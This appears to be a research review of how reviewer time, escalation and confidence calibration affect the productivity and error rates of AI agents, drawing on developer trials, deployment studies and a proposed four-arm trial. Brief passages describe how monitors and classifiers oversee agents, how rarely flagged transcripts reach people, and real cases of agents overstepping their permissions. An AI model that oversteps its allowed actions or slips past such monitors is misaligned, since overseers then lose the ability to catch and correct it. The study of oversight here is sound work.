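Experiments that show people an AI's confidence measure, at most, the time taken to make a single judgement. Productivity studies compare how long people take to complete whole tasks with and without AI, so the totals include any time spent checking the AI's output. These studies can show whether AI still saves time after people have checked as much as they think necessary, but they show much less about whether people checked the right things.

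### A 19% slowdown in early 2025

The best-known study is a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add. The developers chose the issues and forecast how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

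The developers used tools that are now well over a year old, so the slowdown is history and says little about current agents. The trial is still worth studying because METR published the data for every issue. Lijo reanalysed them and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the kind of average:

| What the estimate compares | Adjusted for developers' forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ratio of time with AI to time without | +19% | +23% |
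| Total hours | +24% | +34% |

A manager planning reviewers' hours needs the change in total time, which can differ from the typical ratio (a geometric mean) of time with AI to time without. Suppose two issues would each take an hour by hand, and with AI one takes half an hour and the other two hours. The typical ratio shows no change, because halving and doubling cancel out, but total time rises by 25%, from two hours to two and a half. In METR's data, times varied more with AI than without, so total hours rose by a larger percentage than the typical ratio.

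The unadjusted figures are higher because the randomisation happened to allow AI on issues that developers had expected to take longer, 116 minutes on average compared with 106 for the others. Correcting for this reduces the increase in total hours from 34% to 24%.

With only 16 developers, the direction of the effect is not quite certain. Lijo's method for small samples gives an interval for the 19% figure that just includes zero. Because no developer did the same issue both with and without AI, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

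The benefit of a better escalation policy would be hard to detect in a trial like this. Lijo calculates that the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 25%, and that detecting 10% would take about 1,350 issues. If checking takes up a fifth of a developer's time and escalation removes a quarter of that time, the whole task gets only 5% shorter, which would take about 4,700 issues to detect by the same formula. Timing the checking separately would make the effect much easier to detect.

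The data also include a partial measure of errors, which is the time developers spent fixing their code after review. On the 230 issues for which they recorded it, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance. The measure leaves out errors that reviewers missed, and it doesn't include the time reviewers spent finding the errors they caught.

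Asking developers how much time they saved would not have been a good substitute. Lijo notes that they misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that by February 2026, METR had data on more than 800 tasks but no longer trusted the trial's design.

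The new results suggested a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But an increasing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

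This kind of selection hides part of the saving. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 17%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

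Task times had also become unreliable. Developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent works alone for 40 minutes and the developer then checks the result for ten, the developer could reasonably record either ten minutes or 50. The first figure measures reviewer time and the second measures delay, so a study that doesn't collect them separately may get a mixture.

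METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, setting the tasks itself, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer people might agree to join.

### What 5,305 transcripts can measure

An easier approach is to estimate the time saved from existing agent records. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each day's successful work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time staff spent gave speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

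According to the analysis, these figures are a "soft upper bound" on the real productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small check of eight pull requests, one staff member would not have done three and a half of them without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. Building an optional tool in one hour instead of ten doesn't save nine hours if nobody would have spent the ten. Epoch AI makes the same point about its estimate for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, who would have built less, or built it differently, without AI.

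The transcripts also leave out tasks that people did without AI, and staff members are usually quicker at their own specialities than a generic engineer. The language model tended to give longer estimates than people did. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 1.5x speedup from a 13x speedup, but not from a 2x speedup.

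For measuring review, the bigger problem is how the analysis counts the time people spent. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and adds up those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour and then types one reply may be credited with only ten minutes of work. If the task takes an hour by hand and they spent only that half hour on it, the calculated speedup would be six instead of two. The method can also overcount time, since a one-word reply counts as ten minutes.

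The language model had instructions to treat a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, so errors that nobody noticed count as time saved. A person who approved everything unread would therefore seem more productive than one who checked carefully and sent work back.

The person with the largest speedup ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. The analysis counts each window once, however many agents are running, which avoids the double counting that occurred in the trial. But it can't show whether that person got more useful work done or just checked each piece of work less.

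METR's two reports from November 2026 measure the progress of AI models instead of people's working time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models. For the other report, METR examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

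### More code than people can ship

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain in individual speed reaches finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. The study combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who never did, using the non-adopter's activity from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a trace.

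The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. The cumulative effect of adopting all three was:

| Output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
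| Releases | 1.3 times |

If each pull request took as long to review as before, reviewers would have had 150% more work for 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review time, so this is only an indication of the possible load. The two figures also cover different people, because the releases estimate excludes developers who had not released anything before adoption. It includes only about 13% of those who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent.

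The percentages in the table are averages of each developer's own change, so occasional contributors count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers, so total output probably grew by less than the table suggests.

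They explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the arriving work by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output depends on the arriving work, and σ is how easily more of that work can make up for a lack of human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

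Under this model, saving review time could also be valuable, because halving the human effort that each piece of AI work needs has the same effect as doubling the effort available. With θ at 0.5, halving that effort would raise output by 21% on its own, and would double output if the amount of code also doubled. An escalation policy could achieve this if it halved review effort without letting more errors through.

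But the study estimates σ from the shrinking gains, not from observing people review code. Review may be the bottleneck, or many of the extra commits may not have been worth releasing. Data from four software marketplaces don't rule out either explanation. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose on three of them and changed little on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study's only evidence on quality is downloads and ratings, so it can't show how many errors reached users.

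### Unaided research tasks at OpenAI

For AI research teams, the most detailed figures come from OpenAI. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, double the 23% they completed in March. OpenAI also reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing serving code. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

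According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from a change in what researchers delegate. Researchers who learn which jobs agents do well will hand over more of those, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

None of these rates includes the time researchers spent checking, which can determine whether delegation was worthwhile. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand. Agents complete 46, and the researchers check every result for half an hour and redo the 54 failures. They spend 50 hours checking and 162 redoing work, which saves 88 of the original 300 hours. If each check took 83 minutes, delegation would save no time.

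In this example, knowing exactly which tasks had failed would save at most the 50 hours of checking. The 162 hours of repeated work would remain, so even ideal escalation would save less time than better agents could. The example is too pessimistic in assuming that a failed attempt is worthless, since a researcher can often correct an agent partway through. More than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report involved at least one intervention. This is OpenAI's closest measure of escalations, but an intervention might be a one-line answer or an afternoon of debugging, and the researcher may have stepped in without the agent asking.

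In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. The excluded tasks could well be the ones that take a person longest to check, so success rates for the rest may make the work look easier to review than it is. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI changed its method for the November update, so the two reports' figures aren't strictly comparable.

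Naam also estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the estimate allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. At that success rate, if people redo failed 16-minute tasks by hand, using an agent saves time only when checking each result takes less than 13 minutes.

Agents may save time for people other than their users. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems reported falling attendance, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many hours this saved or record how often the agents' advice was wrong.

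OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes review times for other professional work. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to assess an AI's version of it, according to Lijo. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, reading them all would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. If half the drafts could go unread, the limit would rise to 6.8 times, not counting the effect of errors in the unread half. GDPval assumes that a reviewer notices every unsatisfactory draft, so it can't show how many errors would go uncaught, whether reviewers read all the drafts or only half.

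Open-ended research is harder to check this way because it may be unclear what a correct result would look like. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two rejected papers for which the agents had run AI reviews of their own work. Those reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A person who had seen the reviews earlier might have stopped or redirected the work, although two papers are too few to show how often such warnings are right.

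### Three human judgements out of ten on conference papers

Research teams also spend expert time reviewing papers. In *When Should Humans Step In*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could judge only part of each paper and leave the rest to AI. They used 3,408 papers submitted to the 2019 and 2021 editions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and strength of evidence.

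A language model scored every paper on all ten aspects. The researchers then added human judgements on some of the aspects and used a statistical model to predict the paper's average reviewer score out of ten. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, predictions were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding three human judgements reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the error with all ten human judgements and no AI (0.481). Adding only two also came close. With the other two language models, adding three human judgements brought the error within 0.013 points of the full human result.

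The best rule for choosing aspects considers two things:

value of asking about an aspect = (its effect on the overall score)² × (variance in the human judgement that the AI's scores can't predict)

This again shows the difference between calibration and ranking. A person can add little if an AI marks every paper two points too high but puts them in the right order, because the statistical model can subtract the two points, but can add much more if the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark. Asking people about the aspects on which the AI would probably disagree with them worked clearly worse, since a disagreement may be predictable or have little effect on the overall score.

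In practice, the rule selected the same three aspects for every paper: strength of evidence, originality and significance. Rules that adapted to the AI's scores for each paper did slightly worse. The result supports asking reviewers fewer questions, but it provides no evidence that AI can identify which papers need human review.

Tan and colleagues also replayed old reviews instead of running a field study. A language model extracted the judgements from reviews by people who had evaluated the whole paper, so no reviewer was asked for only three judgements. Someone asked only about originality might read less carefully and reach a different view. The same reviews also supplied the scores that the statistical model had to predict. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, two human judgements closed 86% to 94% of the gap between AI alone and the full set of AI and human judgements,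 compared with 92% to 96% when the scores came from the same reviews.

Tan and colleagues "make no claim about hours saved", because a reviewer has to read the paper no matter how many questions they answer. If reading takes three hours and each judgement six minutes, cutting the number of judgements by 70%, from ten to three, reduces the total time by 18%, from four hours to three hours and 18 minutes.

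Accuracy here means agreement with past reviewers, so a prediction that missed a flaw would count as accurate if all of the paper's reviewers had missed it too. The rule also never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed, so a rare but serious ethical problem would get no human attention. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person judge such aspects and giving a random sample of papers a full review.

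### What the studies recorded

None of these studies reports how confident the agent was in each piece of work, so none can link calibration to time saved. Their other measurements come closer to what a study of escalation would need:

| Study | Review time | Escalations | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer trial | Within total time; fixes after review timed for 230 issues | Not reported | No audit of finished code |
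| Late-2025 developer trial | Within total time, unreliable with several agents | Not reported | Only developers' remarks about quality |
| Transcripts of seven staff | Only in windows with a typed message | Not counted | Unnoticed errors count as successes |
| GitHub study | Not measured | Not measured | Only app ratings and downloads |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | Not reported | Share of tasks with an intervention | Success rates only |
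| GDPval | 109 minutes per task | None, as experts review every draft | Assumes that reviewers miss nothing |
| Replay of conference reviews | Not measured | Simulated, with the same aspects for every paper | Only differences from past reviewers' scores |

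## Why direct evidence on calibration is scarce, and what study would supply it

To isolate calibration, researchers would have to change how well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, keep everything else the same, and record both reviewer time and escaped errors. None of the main cases does all of this:

| Case | What differed | Comparison group | Reviewer minutes | How researchers counted escaped errors | Calibration separated from routing? |
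|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | Number of readers, plus a visible score and marks | Women randomly assigned to double reading | No, only readings | Cancers diagnosed after a clear result | No |
| RADAR at Meta | Risk limit, and whether a person reviewed the change | Other code changes, not random | No, only elapsed time | Reverts and incidents | No |
| Low-risk changes at Vercel | Whether a person had to approve | Low-risk changes that engineers chose to have reviewed | No, only merge time and number of reviews | Reverts | No, the labels carry no confidence |
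| Claude Code's auto mode | Whether a person or a classifier decided | The same 1,053 commands | No | One planted command per session | No |
| HiL-Bench from Scale Labs | Whether the agent had the missing facts or could ask | The same tasks | No, the person is simulated | Tests of the finished work | No, agents state no confidence |
| Fact-checking by Jain and colleagues | Which sentences people judged, and with what help | AI alone and people alone | Ratings per hour | Known answers | No, calibration stayed the same |
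| Dot task by Li and Steyvers | The confidence people saw | Randomly assigned groups | Only the whole session | Known answers | Yes, but people judged every item |
| AI reviewers tested by Lijo | The error rate the reviewer was told | The same drafts with the true rate | Lookups, at an assumed three minutes each | Planted errors | Yes, but the reviewer got every draft |
| 2025 developer trial by METR | Whether developers could use AI | Randomly chosen issues | Only within total time | No audit | No |

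In the cases with real reviewers and real consequences, organisations changed who reviewed what but did not change the score's calibration. In the experiments that changed the confidence or the error rate, the reviewer received every item, so neither could affect which items were reviewed. Most studies in which researchers knew the right answers used artificial tasks, while studies of real work counted only the errors that later surfaced.

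Pooling such different studies wouldn't supply the missing evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the Swedish trial with a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and another in which AI assisted radiologists who were reading alone. The pooled cancer detection rate is 13% higher with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using this figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

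One experiment from November 2026, reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, isolates the effect of calibration, but it measured how exposure to an AI changed people's own judgement, not how long they spent checking its work. In two rounds, 300 people classified items as "blast" (an immature blood cell) or "non-blast". Between the rounds, a third of them saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious, a third saw the same AI's recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. Any difference between the first two groups beyond chance comes from recalibration.

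Many professionals already believe that calibration matters. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians rated the safety of AI agents that prescribe drugs and hand over cases when their confidence is low. They gave an agent with calibrated confidence an average of 3.71 and one with uncalibrated confidence 2.06. These ratings are opinions about hypothetical agents. The study involved no patients and did not measure reviewer hours.

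### A 71% gain on easier work

Comparing companies that use escalation with companies that don't can mislead, and the clearest example is a Stanford study of 51 AI deployments, *The Enterprise AI Playbook*. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed executives and project leaders at 41 organisations and classified each deployment by how much people were involved. Under escalation, the AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions or a sample. Under approval, a person checked every output before anyone acted on it. The median productivity gain was 71% with escalation and 30% with approval.

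Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is partly due to the tasks. Companies typically used escalation for high-volume work with recoverable mistakes, and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Suppose AI cuts the time for password resets by 70% and for contracts by 30%, regardless of how people review its work. If companies use escalation for resets and approval for contracts, escalation will appear to save 40 percentage points more time than approval, even though the choice of review method has no effect.

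Gains in individual functions don't closely match the review method. Field service and clinical documentation typically used approval and gained 80% and 66% on average, while claims processing typically used escalation and gained 50%. The type of AI may matter too, because agentic systems, about a fifth of the sample, also had a median gain of 71%.

Some of the gain follows from how escalation is defined. If all items take equally long, an AI that handles 80% of them alone removes 80% of the handling time, whether or not it handles them correctly. A system that escalated half its items wouldn't have met the definition, however well it chose them.

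The study also included only live deployments that were delivering measurable value, so it would have left out a company that let an AI settle most of its claims and then shut it down because of the errors. Although 61% of the successful projects had followed an earlier failure, the medians describe only the successes. Most of the figures came from the companies, and the comparison doesn't include escaped errors.

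### Companies change thresholds, not calibration

A company that wants fewer reviews can simply move a threshold, as Meta did with RADAR. Recalibration wouldn't have affected RADAR's percentile limits, and Vercel's labels have no confidence figure to recalibrate. So these companies had little reason to compare raw and recalibrated confidence.

Companies also tend to change several things at once. In March 2026, the software company Ona began letting an agent approve low-risk code changes. At the same time, it stopped assigning reviewers automatically and made authors choose their own, according to Stark. The median wait for a first approval then fell from 2 hours 49 minutes. Stark considers automatic approval the most important change, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes.

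### Unlogged minutes and unaudited work

Review software usually records when a person approved something, not how long they spent reading it. An hour between opening a code change and approving it may include a meeting, and the software may miss any reading done in a separate editor.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how many they approve per hour and how often they overrule the AI. Published accounts more often give the volume of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the amount of code people review doesn't show how closely they read it, how many defects they missed or whether the review changed any decision.

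Customer service is an exception, because chat systems record how long each conversation lasts. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, compared chats started by an AI agent with chats handled entirely by people. For one type of escalation, chats lasted 40.8% longer than comparable ones in the human-only group. A count of escalations would not have shown this extra time. Chat length only approximates active time, though, since a worker may have several chats open at once.

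Measuring only time can also mislead. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

To find escaped errors, someone has to check work that the policy was supposed to let people skip. AI companies check very little of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's disclosures that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding-agent runs reached a person for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, which is about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Because people mainly read what the monitors flagged, their findings can't show how many problems the monitors missed.

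### How rare errors enlarge a study

The rarer the errors, the more work a study has to audit. To compare two escape rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of outputs in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. At 12 minutes per audit, the formula gives:

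| Escape rates to tell apart | Audited outputs per arm | Audit hours for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 170 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 925 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 9,400 |

At the $50 to $150 an hour that METR has paid developers, 925 hours would cost about $46,000 to $139,000. Auditors reviewing 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years.

Vercel's trial was far too small for this kind of comparison. Detecting a doubling of its 0.39% revert rate for reviewed low-risk changes would take about 6,000 changes in each group, or ten times as many low-risk changes as Vercel had in total. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of agents overstepping, because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. Showing that a new classifier had halved the 17% miss rate would take about 240 examples per classifier, if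 the old and new classifiers were tested on different examples.

Planting errors makes them common enough to measure how often reviewers notice them. But it can't show whether the agent's confidence would have sent those errors to a reviewer, because the agent stated its confidence before anyone altered the work. How often reviewers catch a planted error also depends on its type. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, but only 44% to 67% of each other type of error.

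### Results that arrive after the model has changed

The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers appeared on January 31, 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). By then, researchers had already tested a newer version of the software. AI agents change much faster. Anthropic published a comparison of its own and OpenAI's permission systems three weeks after the date of the versions tested, and noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all its experimental evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

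An old result about how people react to a confidence figure can still be useful, since people change more slowly than models. But the amount of reviewer time saved depends on the agent's error rate and on how well its confidence separates errors from correct work, and both can change when the model is updated. Ona treats replacing the AI model as a material change to its review policy.

Many of the organisations that publish results, including Anthropic and Vercel, also sell the tool or parts of it. Sellers benefit from showing that their product beats the old procedure, and have much less reason to test whether picking outputs at random would have done nearly as well. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and Anthropic and Vercel both published some unflattering ones. Independent researchers can run the comparison with random picking but seldom have access to a company's reviewers. Lijo's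 540 sessions with AI models would have cost $9.27 at list prices, far less than auditing human reviewers' work would.

### A trial with four arms

A trial could overcome most of these obstacles by keeping one version of the agent and sending the same share of its outputs, say 20%, to people in every arm:

| Arm | Outputs sent to people | What reviewers see | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
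|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | A random 20% | No confidence | – | – |
| Confidence routing | The least confident 20% | No confidence | Random routing | Ranking quality |
| Calibrated display | The least confident 20% | Calibrated confidence | Confidence routing | Showing a figure at all |
| Overconfident display | The least confident 20% | Inflated confidence in the same order | Calibrated display | Calibration of the figure shown |

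For random routing, the researchers would shuffle the agent's confidence figures among its outputs, which would make the figures uninformative without changing how many are high or low. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, choosing by confidence instead of at random reduced escaped errors from 84 to 44. To detect a difference that large, auditors would need to check about 580 outputs in each arm, which would take about 234 hours in total. If the auditors, like the reviewers, noticed only 80% of the errors, they would need to check about 740 per arm.

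Random routing also provides the baseline for calculating how much reviewer time is saved at the same number of escapes. The saving in that batch was 100 hours. Logged review times would replace the assumed 12 minutes per output.

Both display arms send people the same kinds of outputs, because inflating the figures doesn't change their order. Any difference beyond chance in reviewer minutes or catch rates must therefore come from the figures. Li and Steyvers inflated confidence in a similar way in their dot task.

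To test whether calibration changes how many outputs people check, the study would need two more arms. In both, people would review any output whose estimated chance of error exceeded a threshold, such as 2.5%, set by weighing review time against the time lost to an escaped error. One arm would use the agent's raw confidence and the other its recalibrated confidence. The number of outputs reviewed would differ between the arms, so the researchers would compare total hours, including the time lost to escaped errors.

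### Randomising reviewers and auditing both piles

Assigning each output to an arm at random would be easier, but the same reviewer would then see calibrated figures on some outputs and inflated ones on others, and might distrust both after a few bad surprises. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising individual decisions gives biased results when people gradually become more trusting, start ignoring alerts or learn when an algorithm is reliable. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed took repeated exposure into account.

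They recommend that some people always have the algorithm's help, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. The same design, applied to confidence figures, would separate a reviewer's first reaction from the effect of getting used to them. Suppose calibrated figures raise the catch rate by six percentage points on the first day, but growing reliance lowers it by nine points over the next month. A one-day experiment would find a gain of six points, although the lasting effect is a loss of three. Testing reviewers after they stop seeing the figures would show whether they have become worse at working without them.

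All arms should run at the same time, since reviewers improve with practice. Jain and colleagues reran their unassisted baseline partly for this reason. Each arm also needs its own queue, because in a shared queue, time saved in one arm would shorten waits in the others and hide part of the benefit. Adams and colleagues warn that when RADAR takes over low-risk changes, the wait for everything else may change.

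Auditors would check random samples of accepted and escalated outputs in their final form, without knowing the arm, the agent's confidence or whether a person had reviewed the output. Errors in accepted outputs are ones the routing missed, while errors in escalated outputs are ones reviewers missed or introduced. The comparison of the two displays would concentrate on escalated outputs, because the routing is the same in both arms.

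Detecting a fall in the reviewer catch rate from 80% to 70% would take about 290 wrong outputs per arm, or about 830 reviews per arm if 35% of escalated outputs are wrong, as in the earlier batch. Eighty reviewers each spending half an hour a day could finish all four arms in 17 working days, so the agent would need to stay unchanged for less than a month. If differences between reviewers accounted for 5% of the variation in whether they caught an error, the trial would need about two-thirds more reviewers.

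Unlike METR's developer trials, this one wouldn't ask anyone to give up AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part. The overconfident display raises an ethical problem, because researchers would be misleading reviewers, which could let errors through. The researchers could hold back all outputs until the audit was finished, or use completed tasks that nobody depends on. But reviewers might be less careful if they knew their decisions had no consequences.

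The researchers should also decide in advance what escape rate is acceptable. Otherwise they may be tempted to move the threshold afterwards until the results look acceptable. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) set its target in advance for a model that judges synthetic cases such as releasing payments and containing security threats. Even with calibrated confidence, the system missed its error target on both parts of the benchmark, and the cases it accepted included security errors made with high confidence.

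### Is it enough to know that the whole system works?

A manager could reasonably object that a company needs to know only whether its system saves time without letting too many errors through, not which part of the system produces that result. A logistics firm in the Stanford study used AI to process more than 100,000 invoices a year with 85% accuracy, and went from seven full-time staff to two. Its president said, "What we care is immediate cost saving", and was content with 80% accuracy.

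That could be a sound decision. Five full-time jobs are roughly 10,000 hours a year. If the staff used to make no mistakes, and 15,000 invoices a year are now wrong and not corrected before use, the system saves time as long as dealing with each one later takes less than 40 minutes. The president can make this calculation without knowing anything about calibration, but needs to know how many errors go uncaught.

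Checking a whole system against a limit also takes much less work than comparing two versions of it. If auditors check 299 outputs and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs contain one. That takes about 60 hours. Vercel did something similar with reverts. Its upper bound on the revert rate for unreviewed changes was 0.6%, below the 1% safety limit that Phamous and colleagues had set. The objection is therefore mostly right for a company deciding whether to keep a system it already has.

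The argument for measuring only time saved is less convincing when the company wants to improve the system or has to replace the model. A system can save time because most of the work is easy, even if its confidence scores are no better than chance at picking which outputs to review. The company would then be paying for a useless score, which it could discover by reviewing a random selection of outputs for a few weeks. A new model might also have the same overall accuracy but be worse at ranking outputs by how likely they are to be correct, so the company would have to audit the system again without knowing which outputs to check.

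A result for the whole system may not show what to fix. Lijo describes a study in which management consultants worked on a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. The GPT-4 users may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little reason to check an answer that mattered only to an experiment. Telling them the model's error rate would help only if they trusted it too much.
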